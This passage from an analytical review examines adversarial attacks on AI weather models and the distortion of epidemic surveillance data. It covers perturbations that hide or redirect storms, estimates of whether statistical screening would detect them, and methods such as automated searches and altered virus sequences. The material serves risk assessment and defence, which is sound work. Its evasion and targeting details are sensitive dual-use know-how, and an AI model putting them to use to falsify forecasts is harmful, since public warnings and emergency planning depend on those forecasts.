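The largest effects would be of little use to an attacker. The extra wind of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h), averaged over 12 hours, is close to hurricane strength, and few forecasters would believe that an ordinary city was about to be 24.6 °C warmer than expected. The smaller effects in the table are more worrying because they produce forecasts that are alarming but still possible.

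Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real disasters by altering the analyses two and a half days before each one peaked. One was Cyclone Amphan, which brought heavy rain and floods to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. After the attack, GenCast forecast no rain in the target region. The intermediate forecast states looked plausible, with the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

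The attack on forecasts of the 2006 European heatwave targeted only the eastern part, but it also removed the heat from neighbouring areas. The forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea were too low to be convincing during a heatwave. An attacker could probably avoid this by targeting a particular temperature rather than the lowest possible one.

The third case was Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The attack lowered the forecast wind where the storm had come ashore and raised it at another point on the coast, and the forecast track moved to the new point. The researchers tracked the storm by its lowest air pressure, which the attack had not targeted, so the model had moved the whole storm and not just its wind. These three chosen examples do not show how often such an attack would fail.

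All the ensemble members in these tests started from the same altered analyses. An agency's ensemble may start its members from slightly different analyses, and a change designed for one starting point might not work for all of them. This possibility remains untested for this attack.

### Whether a weather centre could notice the added noise

Ordinary screening looks for readings with large errors and would miss changes this small. Imgrund and colleagues therefore considered a stronger check, a chi-square test of whether the errors in a whole analysis vary more than usual. They also assumed that the defender knows the usual variance exactly, which no real centre does.

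They calculated that this test would detect the smallest change that produced an extreme forecast 3.07% of the time for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The two older attacks need much more noise, so the test would detect them at least 95% of the time, except for one attack on temperature, which it would detect 46% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on how many false alarms the centre accepts, which the paper does not state. A test for increased variance raises an alarm at least as often during an attack as on a normal day, so the false-alarm rate was presumably no more than 0.20%. A more tolerant centre would do much better. With 5 million independent values, an estimate of the variance has a relative standard error of

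$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.063\%$$

An attack that increases the noise by 0.08% raises the variance by 0.16%, or 2.5 standard errors. If the centre accepted one false alarm in every 20 analyses, it would detect about 80% of such attacks.

The same calculation supports the larger of the two interpretations of ε. If the changes were 0.08% as large as the background error, they would increase the variance by less than one part in a million. The test would then raise an alarm equally often for wind and for rain, but the reported rates differ by a factor of 15.

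Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a workable defence. The conclusion still seems right for this test, but mainly because no centre knows its error variance to within 0.16%. The size of the errors changes with the weather and the season by far more than that. Errors at neighbouring points are also related, so 5 million values contain much less independent information than the calculation assumes.

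The published version of the paper suggests checking whether winds, temperatures and pressures are physically consistent with one another. This test might work better, because the attack does not force the values it alters to be consistent. Genuine analyses also contain some inconsistencies, so a centre would again have to accept false alarms.

### From the analysis back to the satellite

The largest difference between the experiment and a real attack is that the experiment changes the analysis directly. An attacker could do that only by breaking into the weather centre. Someone who controlled a satellite could falsify only its measurements, which data assimilation would then combine with the background and all the other observations.

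In the single-temperature formula for assimilation, a false reading moves the analysis by the size of the error times the weight of the reading. If a satellite has a weight of 1% at some grid point, its reading would have to be wrong by about seven standard deviations of the background error to move the analysis by 0.071 standard deviations, and screening would probably reject an error that large. With a weight of 10%, an error of 0.7 standard deviations would be enough, and it would easily pass screening. A satellite might have that much weight over a remote ocean it had just crossed, but hardly everywhere.

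The attacker could not choose the changes freely either. The attack on GenCast sets each variable at each height separately, but weather satellites measure radiation, much of it from deep layers of air, and the assimilation system works out temperatures and humidities from those measurements. It is not known whether any set of false radiation measurements would produce the pattern the attack requires.

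Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise limit represents what one satellite could do, and that the defender in their detection test is far stronger than a real one. They also expect learned forecasting systems to include assimilation, which would let an attacker compute gradients back to individual observations. ECMWF's AI-DOP, which forecasts from observations without an analysis, is a step in that direction. For the models that agencies run today, the noise limit is only an estimate of what a satellite could do, and nobody has tested it with a real assimilation system.

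The attacker also has to falsify the observations before the centre makes its analysis from them, so they don't yet know the exact starting point of the forecast. The published paper suggests using a forecast of the next two analyses instead, but the attack it describes takes the actual analyses as input, and the paper gives no separate results for predicted ones. An ordinary short forecast has errors about 14 times as large as the attack's changes, so changes designed for the predicted state might work less well on the real one.

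The attacker also needs the model's parameters. Without them, the attacker would have to try many inputs to learn how the model reacts, and an operational model accepts only one set of observations at a time. At one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 trials would take 500 days. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead train an imitation of the model on the agency's published forecasts, although this would also be slow. Even where the original model is public, agencies often fine-tune it, so an attacker who had only the original would need the two versions to react alike.

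A weather centre makes a new forecast several times a day. If the false data stopped after one cycle, an invented storm would probably vanish from the next forecast, and a hidden one would reappear while there was still time to prepare. The attacker would have to keep supplying false data until people had acted on the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues think that continuing over several cycles could help the attacker, because each false analysis affects the next background and the attacker could spread smaller changes over the cycles. But genuine observations would also correct the analysis at every cycle, and the experiment did not test this kind of attack, since it altered only one pair of analyses.

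### The attack on FourCastNet

Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, another published AI weather model, also with white-box access and ERA5 data. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. When they set no limit on the changes to the input, the false temperature forecast was closer to this target than to the real temperatures at 24 hours.

The researchers then made the attack less conspicuous by changing only the temperature two metres above the ground and penalising extreme values and abrupt jumps. They did this over the whole globe in one test and over part of South America in another. The attack still changed the forecast, but in the South American test the false temperatures did not match the target pattern. The researchers think this may be because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas.

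The researchers describe the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The model's developers had added noise of 0.3 standard deviations to all its inputs and found little effect on the average forecast. The overall size of the changes over South America was 0.105 times that of the noise, and the overall size of the global temperature changes was 0.565 times.

This comparison is misleading, because the noise covered about 21 million values while the South American changes covered only 60,000. The typical change at each of those points was therefore

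$$0.3 \times 0.105 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{20{,}764{,}800}{60{,}000}} \approx 0.59$$

standard deviations, about twice the random noise. Temperatures near the ground have a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C over the whole globe. If the model scales its inputs in the usual way, the attack changed the temperature by more than 10 °C at a typical point in the region. The same calculation for the global test gives about 15 °C. Comparison with the background would very likely expose errors that large, even if the false values were smooth.

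The attack also changed the temperature without changing air pressure or wind. Arif and colleagues present this as a way to avoid attention, but the mismatch could also help a defender detect the attack, since a large body of air cannot warm by 10 °C without affecting the pressure around it. The experiment shows that false inputs can alter FourCastNet's forecasts and that the model cannot detect them, but it is much weaker evidence than the GenCast experiment that such inputs could get past a weather service.

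### Cyclone tracks in GraphCast

GraphCast matters more to agencies because NOAA built its operational AI model from it. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026), a conference abstract from the University of Geneva, reports attacks on Operational GraphCast, a version with 0.25-degree grid spacing. Standard attack methods were effective at controlling the tracks it forecast for tropical cyclones.

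The false cyclones looked unrealistic because temperature, wind and the height of pressure surfaces changed less sharply across them than across real storms. AI weather models tend to blur small features, and the attacks made this worse, even in a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned to show finer detail. A forecaster might notice such a storm, but blurring is so common in ordinary AI forecasts that it would be weak evidence of tampering. The abstract does not include the size of the changes to the observations or the attacks' success rate.

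Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, let the attacker draw the desired cyclone track. In one example, they redirected the forecast of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries, where a false warning could move energy prices. GraphCast does not forecast tracks directly. A separate program called TempestExtremes finds the cyclones in its output by fixed rules, which have no gradients. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the program and computed gradients through that network.

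In their main experiment, they altered GraphCast's finished forecast rather than its input. For three-day forecasts, TempestExtremes found the attacker's track in 56% of cases, compared with 32% for the next best method they tried. They counted a track as found if at least half of its points lay within one degree of the cyclone that TempestExtremes reported. The rate was 75% for ten major cyclones followed for nine and a half days, with the limit widened to two degrees.

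Someone who can rewrite a finished forecast has already broken into the agency or its distribution system and does not need to mislead a model. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of what false observations could do. Deng and colleagues also use their altered forecasts to guide a search for false inputs. The search can change each value by up to three standard deviations, which would be an enormous error in an analysis. It does not show that changes as small as those in the GenCast attack could produce a track the attacker chose.

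### Why learned models are easier to attack

Mahendran and colleagues point to gradients as the main difference between learned and physics-based models. Small changes could mislead both kinds, but developers build neural networks so that software can compute gradients through them automatically. According to the paper, finding harmful changes for physics-based forecasting systems would take too much time and computing to be feasible.

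Ueyama and colleagues needed about 14 seconds for each rerun of a simplified GenCast attack that extended only 12 hours ahead. Calculating how one physics-based forecast responds to its starting values takes far more computing, and an attacker would have to do it many times before the observations went out of date.

But "not feasible" is probably too strong. ECMWF's data assimilation already uses gradients of a simplified version of its physics-based model to fit short forecasts to observations. Research on weather control has used similar methods. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed steering storms with small, well-chosen changes to the atmosphere, and researchers have since tested such changes in physics-based models. A government with its own weather centre would have the expertise and computers for such an attack, but it would still need a close copy of the target agency's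 system.

Another advantage of physics-based models is that their equations tie wind, pressure and temperature together, so the model may quickly damp a change to the starting state that breaks the balance between them. A neural network has only learned how these variables relate in its training data, and it may react unpredictably to a combination that never occurs in nature. A gradient-based search is very good at finding such combinations.

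### A flaw in the model or in the atmosphere's predictability

The atmosphere itself is sensitive to small changes. If a slightly different starting state would really have changed Katrina's path, a model that moves the storm is responding correctly. The attack would then exploit the limits of weather prediction, and a better model would not remove the danger.

A model can be very sensitive to well-aimed changes without being faulty. For small changes, the effect on a forecast is roughly the sum of g_i × δ_i, where δ_i is the change to one input value and g_i is the forecast's sensitivity to it. If the N changes are random and independent with standard deviation ε, they partly cancel, and their typical effect is ε√(Σg_i²). If an attacker instead makes changes of the same overall size in proportion to the sensitivities, the effect is √N times as large. With 5 million values, √N is about 2,200.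 The changes in the GenCast attack are a fourteenth the size of the background error, but they could in principle have about 160 times its typical effect.

That figure is too high for the real atmosphere, where errors at nearby points are correlated. With 50,000 independent values instead of 5 million, it would be about 16. But the argument applies to any model, including a perfect one. For the same reason, adding random noise to a model's inputs, as FourCastNet's developers did, is almost no help in predicting how the model would respond to an attack.

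The contents of the altered forecasts provide better evidence. Ueyama and colleagues, who are interested in weather control, want to find changes that would actually reduce heavy rain. They compared the GenCast attack with their own method, which keeps the altered state closer to states that are likely under the model. Both methods could change only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the rain.

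The attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas, while the researchers' own method removed between 31% and 85%, depending on its strength. In the attack's forecasts for India and Mozambique, the rain almost disappeared without increasing nearby. The researchers' method moved some of it to neighbouring areas, which is more realistic because the moisture has to go somewhere. The attack also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, whereas this kind of heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers.

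These results suggest that much of the attack's power comes from flaws in GenCast. They are consistent with the implausible cold in the 2006 heatwave test and the blurred cyclones in GraphCast. The apparently natural end of Amphan is evidence against this, but it is a single case, and the team that designed the attack judged how natural it looked. Ueyama and colleagues were also comparing their own method with a competitor that they had adapted to a task it was not designed for.

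Another approach is to give the altered starting state to a different model. If the second model's forecast changes in the same way, the effect is less likely to be a peculiarity of the first. Ueyama and colleagues tested attacks designed for GenCast on GraphCast in three cases. The forecast rain also fell in India and Brazil, but the attack did not reduce it enough in Japan, where the rain came from a typhoon. An attacker may therefore sometimes succeed without the exact model. However, GenCast and GraphCast both learned from ERA5 and may share the same flaws, so the result does not show that the real atmosphere would react in the same way.

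Ueyama and colleagues have not yet tried the altered starting state in a physics-based model, which would be a stronger test. They explain that physics-based and learned models prepare their inputs differently, and that a physics-based model requires a starting state in which wind, pressure and temperature are in balance. If the changes died away in the physics-based model, this might be only because they were unbalanced. To rule this out, researchers would have to balance the altered state and check that the attack still misled the learned model before running both models.

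If the physics-based model also moved the storm, the real atmosphere would probably be sensitive to the change. If it did not, the sensitivity would be an error in the learned model, at least for that change. The physics-based model could still be vulnerable to other changes designed for it.

The same sensitivities also have legitimate uses. Froelich and Engelke mention researchers who used them to construct a more extreme version of a real heatwave and study how bad such an event could become. Those researchers also need to know whether the real atmosphere would respond as the model does.

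## How false reports distort epidemic forecasts

The attack on GenCast required a computer search over millions of values. An epidemic forecast has far fewer inputs. A forecast for the next few weeks depends mainly on the current number of cases or hospital admissions and how fast that number is changing. Forecasters take both from surveillance data, which anyone who files reports can distort without knowing how the model works.

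### Level and growth

Suppose the true numbers of cases in three successive weeks are 100, 120 and 144, so the epidemic grows by a factor of 1.2 a week. The table compares an agency that receives reports of half the cases every week with one that receives reports of a shrinking share.

| | True cases | Reports cover 50% every week | Reports cover 50%, 45%, then 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
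| Week 2 | 120 | 60 | 54 |
| Week 3 | 144 | 72 | 57.6 |
| Weekly growth | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.08, 1.07 |

If N is the true number of cases, p the share that reaches the agency and C the reported count, then C = pN, and the growth the agency sees is

$$\frac{C_{t+1}}{C_t} = \frac{N_{t+1}}{N_t} \times \frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}$$

If the share of cases reported stays constant, it does not affect the apparent growth rate. If the share drops from 50% to 45%, a true growth factor of 1.2 is multiplied by 45/50, or 0.9, and appears as 1.08.

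Four weeks later, the true count would be 299. An agency that knows about half the cases are missing might double its forecast to make up for them. Doubling gives the correct 299 with the steady reports but only 149 with the falling ones, because there the agency has also underestimated the growth.

The error in growth lasts only while the share keeps changing. If the share stays at 40% after week 3, the reported growth returns to 1.2 the following week, although the level remains too low. If the share then recovers to 50% in a single week, cases seem to grow by a factor of 1.5, and the agency sees a false surge. Hiding the growth completely would require the share to fall by a sixth every week. Starting from 50%, it would be down to 8% after ten weeks, and the hospitals would probably have noticed by then.

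Even if the share of infections that go unreported is constant, it can distort a longer forecast, because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. Suppose each infected person in a town of 10,000 would infect 1.5 others if everyone were susceptible. Once 4,000 people have had the disease and become immune, the figure is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. An agency that has counted only 2,000 of those infections calculates 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and forecasts further growth, so under-reporting has made its forecast too high. Modellers therefore try to estimate the unreported share, for instance from blood tests for antibodies.

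### Honest errors and delays

Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of Britain's daily counts for 25 September to 2 October 2020 because it was loading laboratory results into an old spreadsheet format with too few rows. The published count rose 1%, from 6,874 on the first of those days to 6,968 on the last. With the missing tests, it would have risen 50%, from 7,831 to 11,754. The share of positive tests included in the published counts had fallen from 88% to 59%. The agency then added the backlog, and the count for 4 October jumped to 22,961.

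A nowcast would not have prevented this, because it corrects only for delays that resemble past ones. If hospitals normally report 80% of a week's admissions by publication day, the nowcast divides the first count by 0.8. If they report only 640 of 1,000 admissions in time, it gives 800.

When reporting improves, an epidemic seems to grow faster than it does. Pullano and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that French surveillance detected 7% of symptomatic COVID-19 cases in mid-May 2020 and 38% by the end of June. That change would have raised the reported count more than fivefold if the true number of cases had stayed the same.

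Errors that stay about the same size do less harm, because a modeller who knows their size can allow for them. For example, late reports, incomplete registers and misclassification cause vaccination records to misstate the status of roughly 5–15% of people, according to Su, Das and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*.

### Misreporting by governments and individuals

Governments may understate an outbreak to protect trade, tourism or their reputation. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, Chinese officials had reported 37 cases in Beijing. On 20 April, after a military doctor had publicly disputed the official figures, they raised the count to 339. A model fitted to the earlier reports would have underestimated the size of the outbreak, and the correction would have looked like a ninefold increase in cases.

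A government can also stop reporting. Tanzania's official COVID-19 count stayed at 509 from May 2020 until the following year, when a new president reversed the policy. Forecasters can at least see from missing data that something is wrong, which a plausible false series would hide. It is often hard to tell from the counts alone whether a government is hiding cases or not testing for them.

Individuals also misreport their own behavior. In a Kenyan study cited by Su and colleagues, only 12% of people said they did not wear a mask, but observers found that nearly 90% did not. The gap was similar across demographic groups. Some people may have feared a penalty, and others may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

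Suppose masks cut transmission by 30% if everyone wears one, and each infected person would infect two others if nobody wore one. Each infected person would then infect an average of 1.47 others if 88% of people wore masks, and 1.94 if 10% did. An agency that believed the survey's figure of 88% and had no other data would expect much slower growth than if it used 10%.

In practice, the agency would also see cases or admissions rising, and its model would fit them by assuming a more infectious virus. To match a true reproduction number of 1.94 while assuming 88% of people wore masks, the model would need a reproduction number of 2.64 without masks. Its forecast for the next few weeks might be quite accurate, but it would greatly overestimate how much masks were already reducing spread, so advice based on it could be wrong.

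People may also falsify health data for money or other personal benefit. *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), describes patients who might fake a result to move up a surgery waiting list or avoid stigma. It also mentions phantom billing, in which a practitioner charges an insurer for services that no patient received. In one set of American healthcare fraud cases, prosecutors charged 193 people over losses of $1.6 billion. Where an agency uses insurance claims for surveillance, such fraud could add nonexistent illnesses to its data, even if the fraudsters did not intend to affect the forecast.

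### A model of dishonest reporting

Su and colleagues treat misreporting as a game between the public and a health agency. Their model is about controlling an epidemic through policy, and they say forecasting is not its focus, but it does describe how an agency might decide how much to trust doubtful reports.

Each week the agency asks people whether they are vaccinated and whether they wear a mask, but 30% of the population never answers. People who are vaccinated and wear a mask have no reason to lie. The others can tell the truth or falsely claim to comply. The agency also sees hospital admissions, which in the model equal 5% of symptomatic infections and are never falsified.

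In simplified notation, the public's utility is

$$u = e^{-aR_c}\,(I_v\,\ell_v + I_m\,\ell_m) + \lambda_1 A$$

Here ℓ_v and ℓ_m are 1 for a false claim about vaccination or masks and 0 otherwise. The rewards for lying, such as keeping access to a workplace or avoiding a fine, are I_v = 1 for vaccination and I_m = 0.5 for masks. R_c, the control reproduction number, is how many people each infected person infects under the current measures. The first factor, with a = 0.5, shrinks the rewards as the epidemic gets worse, because closures and job losses hurt liars too. A measures how accurately the agency can infer people's real behaviour from their reports, and λ₁ = 0.2 is how much the public values that accuracy.

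Someone who has neither a vaccine nor a mask but claims to have both gains 1.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.91 when R_c is 1, but only 0.55 when R_c is 2. A purely selfish person would lie in either case, because one false report hardly affects the epidemic. Su and colleagues therefore use the formula to describe the population as a whole.

The agency looks for beliefs about people's behaviour that leave as little uncertainty as possible but still predict hospital admissions well enough. The squared error of the predicted admissions, D, must on average stay below a limit. The solution resembles Bayes' rule with an extra factor:

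$$q(\theta \mid m) \;\propto\; g(m \mid \theta)\; q(\theta)\; e^{-\lambda_2 D(\theta)}$$

The left side is the probability that someone who sends message m really behaves in way θ. On the right, g is how often people who behave that way send that message, and q(θ) is the probability the agency gave that behaviour beforehand. The last factor lowers the probability of behaviour that doesn't fit the hospital figures, and λ₂ sets how strongly it does so.

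Suppose the agency believes that 40% of people wear masks and that 60% of the rest falsely say they do. It then expects 76% of people to say they wear one, and 53% of those claims to be true. If the hospital figures are half as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, the agency lowers its estimate of the probability that a claim is true from 53% to 36%.

The game has three types of equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, everyone tells the truth. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone claims full compliance, so the agency learns nothing from the reports and has to rely on its earlier beliefs and the hospital figures. In partial pooling, only some of the people who don't comply lie. Partial pooling requires an intermediate value of λ₁, because people all lie if they care little about accuracy and are all honest if they care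 a great deal.

The simulations covered 10,000 people over 26 weeks, with 100 runs for each setting. Su and colleagues based the deception rates on earlier studies, using 5–15% for vaccination and 40–80% for masks. The table shows when R_c first fell below 1, which is when an epidemic starts to shrink. The "low start" has a vaccination rate of 0.05 and a masking rate of 0.10, and the "high start" has 0.15 for both.

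| Reports | Low start | High start |
|---|---|---|
| All honest (separating) | week 17 | week 5 |
| Some false (partial pooling) | week 24 | week 9 |
| All claim compliance (pooling) | not within 26 weeks | week 18 |
| No reports and no recommendations | not within 26 weeks | not within 26 weeks |

The paper's abstract says that good strategies can control the epidemic even when dishonesty is pervasive, but for pooling this is true only of the high start.

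The results depend on some generous assumptions. The researchers chose the type of equilibrium for each run, so the simulations do not show which type would arise. In their appendix, they prove that universal honesty is unstable whenever a false claim about masks brings any reward, so the separating case is an ideal rather than a prediction. They also assume that people follow the agency's recommendations, including people who lie about wearing masks.

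The exact weeks deserve little weight for another reason. The paper gives the reproduction number as

$$R_c = R_0\,\frac{(1-\delta)\,\psi + (1-\eta)\,\mu}{\psi + \mu}$$

where ψ is the vaccination rate, η the masking rate, δ = 0.45 the vaccine's efficacy and μ the natural death rate. The values in the paper's parameter list make R₀, the figure without any measures, about 2.9. With a lifespan of about 75 years, μ is so small beside ψ that the fraction is almost exactly 1 − δ, or 0.55. R_c would then be about 1.6 however many people wore masks, and could not fall below 1. The simulations must have used other values or a different calculation. It is still plausible that more honest reports lead to faster control.

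Su and colleagues also compared their adaptive policy with one that varied its recommendations at random. In the partial-pooling case with a low start, the adaptive policy lowered the peak number of hospital patients from 58 to 37 per 10,000 people. But that policy used hospital admissions as well as reports, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reports contributed.

Nonresponse delayed control of the epidemic more than stronger incentives to lie did. Increasing the share of people who did not answer delayed control by about seven weeks with honest reports and three weeks with pooling. Increasing the rewards for lying delayed it by about two weeks and one week, respectively. The paper does not make clear whether the two changes were comparable in size.

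In a more realistic test, the team took 27 weeks of CDC vaccination data and federal hospital data for what the paper calls 52 US states and added artificial distortions to the reports. The method's error in estimating vaccination was 72% lower than that of the best alternative when false reporting depended on a person's risk, 34% lower when the distortion was persistent, and 21% lower when it was coordinated. For random errors that averaged zero, simpler methods did about as well.

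Methods that took the reports at face value did better when the bias drifted over time. This weakness matters for forecasting because a drifting bias distorts apparent growth, as in the example of 50%, 45% and 40%. The test used vaccination reports rather than case counts, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle that example.

Su and colleagues offer further real-world evidence that distortions have a structure, but most of it concerns the spread of false COVID-19 stories on social media, where a small share of the stories accounted for most of the sharing. This is little evidence of how people answer a health agency's questions. In a case study in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026), false reports lead an authority to overestimate compliance and respond too late or too weakly.

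The method would also fail if the hospital figures were wrong, because it treats them as accurate. It assumes that a fixed share of infections leads to admission. If a milder variant halved that share, admissions would fall for a reason unrelated to behaviour, and the agency might believe claims it should doubt.

### Searches, social media and web reports

Clinical and laboratory surveillance can lag weeks or months behind an outbreak, as Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017) write in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*. Internet data could provide faster and cheaper surveillance, because people often search for their symptoms before they see a doctor. The studies cited in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field, also use social media, maps of people's movements and retail sales. HealthMap, a system that Chang and colleagues describe, searches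 web texts for signs of outbreaks.

The best-known attempt to track flu through web searches was Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It estimated the current share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, days before the CDC published its figure. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and only a few years of weekly data, some terms were bound to match by chance. Searches about high-school basketball, for instance, follow the flu season because both peak in winter.

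Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came in spring, outside the usual flu season. Google revised the system, which then overestimated flu. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

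Nobody is known to have attacked Google Flu Trends. A common explanation for its 2013 error was that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought this could not explain two years of high estimates, and that changes to Google's search service were a more likely cause. For example, Google had begun to suggest related searches, which could lead someone with a cough to look up flu. The model stayed the same even though the relationship between searches and illness had changed.

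Priedhorsky and colleagues describe disease surveillance as a communication channel, in which illness is the message and searches or clinic reports are the noisy signal. The "deceptiveness" in their title can arise without anyone intending to deceive, as when a search term rises and falls with flu for years by coincidence and then stops. They recommend using internet data to complement traditional surveillance, and Lazer and colleagues likewise found that combining Google's estimates with slightly older CDC data worked better than using either alone.

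Someone could deliberately distort a flu estimate based on web searches by automating searches for symptoms. Suppose people in a small state make 10,000 such searches a week, and a model's estimate rises in proportion to them. Adding 2,000 automated searches would raise the estimate by 20%. In a country with two million searches, the same increase would take 400,000 automated ones, and search companies try to filter out automated traffic. A false rumour of an outbreak might be more effective, because it would lead real people to search, and filters for automated traffic should not remove their searches. Lazer and colleagues warned that the temptation to manipulate such data would grow as the forecasts became more successful.

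### Dengue forecasts and errors in climate data

*Aedes* mosquitoes spread dengue, a viral disease. Warmth speeds up the mosquito's growth and the virus's development inside it, and rain fills the containers where the mosquitoes breed. Because cases follow the weather by one to three months, health agencies can use temperature and rainfall to anticipate outbreaks. EWARS, which the World Health Organization's tropical disease programme developed with several countries, combines weather data with recent dengue reports. D-MOSS, a system built for Vietnam, also uses seasonal outlooks to forecast several months ahead.

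These forecasts inherit errors from the weather data as well as from the case reports. Many models are roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of cases, so an error in temperature multiplies the forecast. Suppose a model associates each extra degree in the monthly average with 15% more cases on the logarithmic scale. If the temperature is 1 °C too high, the forecast is e^0.15 = 1.16 times what it should be. With an error of 4 °C, as large as the one that bad snow reports caused in parts of the Alps in July 2024, it would be 1.82 times too high. (Dengue is not a problem in the high Alps, but malaria and dengue models for other regions use the same archive.)

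Brief tampering with temperature readings would hardly matter, because a thermometer that reads 5 °C too warm for half an hour changes the monthly average by less than 0.01 °C. An attacker would have to distort the readings for weeks, over an area large enough to affect the model's input. Rainfall is easier to get wrong, since a single false downpour can dominate a monthly total. The false downpours in the ERA5 dataset, known as "rain bombs", could distort totals by accident in parts of Africa where agencies use rainfall to anticipate malaria.

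The delay between weather and disease gives the agency some protection. A forecast that uses temperatures from two months ago can often use the final version of ERA5 instead of the provisional one, and new case reports will soon show whether the expected outbreak is happening. An agency loses much of that protection if it uses a seasonal outlook for earlier warning.

The same temperature error can have opposite effects in different places. Transmission by the main dengue mosquito seems to peak at about 29 °C and falls at higher temperatures. In a cool highland town, a reading that is too warm leads to too high a dengue forecast. Where it is already hotter than 29 °C, the same error would make the forecast too low if the model includes the peak.

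Bad case reports can also cause a model to learn a false relationship between weather and disease. If floods close clinics and dengue patients go unrecorded, cases will seem to fall after heavy rain. A model trained on those records would forecast too few cases after the next flood, even if its rainfall data were perfect. This would have the effect of training-data poisoning, though nobody intended it.

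### Attacks from outside

No outsider is known to have broken into a disease surveillance system and falsified counts to mislead a forecast. The closest well-documented incidents cut off the data instead. In December 2021, a ransomware attack on Maryland's health department stopped it from publishing daily COVID-19 cases for about two weeks as the Omicron variant was spreading, but forecasters could see that the data were missing.

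Experiments are also scarce. Chang and colleagues collected 101 security papers on healthcare AI from ten years and found only one attack on machine learning for epidemiology, which did not involve a forecast. In *Vulnerability of pangolin SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignment to adversarial attack*, Meiseles, Motro and colleagues misled pangolin, a program that assigns samples of the COVID-19 virus to lineages, or family branches, from their genetic sequences.

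The attack changes letters in the recorded sequence until the program's learned model, pangoLEARN, assigns it to the wrong lineage. Two or three changes in a genome of about 30,000 letters are often enough. For some groups of sequences, 98–100% of the attacks succeeded. This is a white-box input attack, so the attacker would need access to the model's internals and would have to alter the sequences before the program reads them.

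Virus sequences reported under the wrong lineage could affect a forecast that allows for a new variant. Suppose cases of the new variant grow by a factor of 1.5 a week while cases of the old one shrink by a factor of 0.9. If the new variant makes up 20% of cases, total cases grow by a factor of 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. If false sequences make its share seem to be only 5%, the agency calculates a factor of 0.93 and forecasts a decline. An attacker would need to disguise three quarters of the new variant's samples, which would be difficult unless very few laboratories were sequencing the virus.

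Pangolin also offers a method that places a new sequence on a family tree of known ones, without using a learned model. *SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignments using phylogenetic placement* (2024) compared the two methods and favoured the family tree for its accuracy, rather than for any resistance to poisoning. An agency that ran both could treat disagreement as a warning of tampering, although the two also disagree on untampered data.

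Chang and colleagues point out that a few altered records can have a large effect on groups with little data. In an epidemic, such groups would include a new variant or a small region with few laboratories.

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisoned the training data of an epidemic forecasting model. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoors in forecasting, notes that earlier backdoor research on time series mostly concerned classifiers of physiological and activity signals. Lin and colleagues attacked forecasting models with BackTime, but none of their datasets were about disease.

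Experiments on general forecasting models give some idea of what an input attack could do. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on six models trained on many kinds of data, which an agency could use on its own data without further training. The eight test datasets included electricity use, sales and weather but no disease counts. The closest to disease counts was the number of births in the United States.

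In the white-box tests on the births data, the attack raised the average error of one model, TimesFM, to about 31 times its normal value, but raised the error of another, UniTS, by only 6%. When the attacker could only submit inputs and see the forecasts, TimesFM's error was still about four times normal. Zhang and colleagues warn that such ratios can exaggerate the harm when a model's normal error is very small.

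The changes to the inputs were also not especially small. The attacker could alter from a quarter to all of the past values. The limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series, or up to one standard deviation for data scaled to a variance of 1. A health agency would probably notice if every weekly count for two years changed by that much.

Two findings matter more for disease forecasting than the size of the errors. Shifting or rescaling a whole forecast was easier than changing one part of it, and an attacker who wants to hide an epidemic's growth needs that kind of general change. The forecasts were also most sensitive to the latest values in the series. Agencies expect the latest values in surveillance data to be incomplete and to need revision, so a false number there would be easier to mistake for an ordinary late report.

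## How health agencies check surveillance data and combine forecasts

Every week, American hospitals must report to the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) how many people they admitted with influenza, COVID-19 or RSV, a respiratory virus most dangerous to infants and older people. Research teams use these counts to forecast admissions. The CDC describes much of this process publicly, so it is possible to work out which false reports each check would probably catch.

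### From the hospital to the national count

Under the current rules, which took effect on 1 November 2024, hospitals must fill in 48 fields, 21 of which give new admissions by disease and age group, according to the CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Reporting* (2024). Each report covers a week from Sunday to Saturday and is due the following Tuesday night. A hospital can send its own figures or have a hospital group, state or outside company send them. An attacker who broke into such an intermediary could change many hospitals' reports at once, and no single hospital would stand out. A hospital could still notice, because the CDC trains staff to compare the figures in NHSN with what they submitted.

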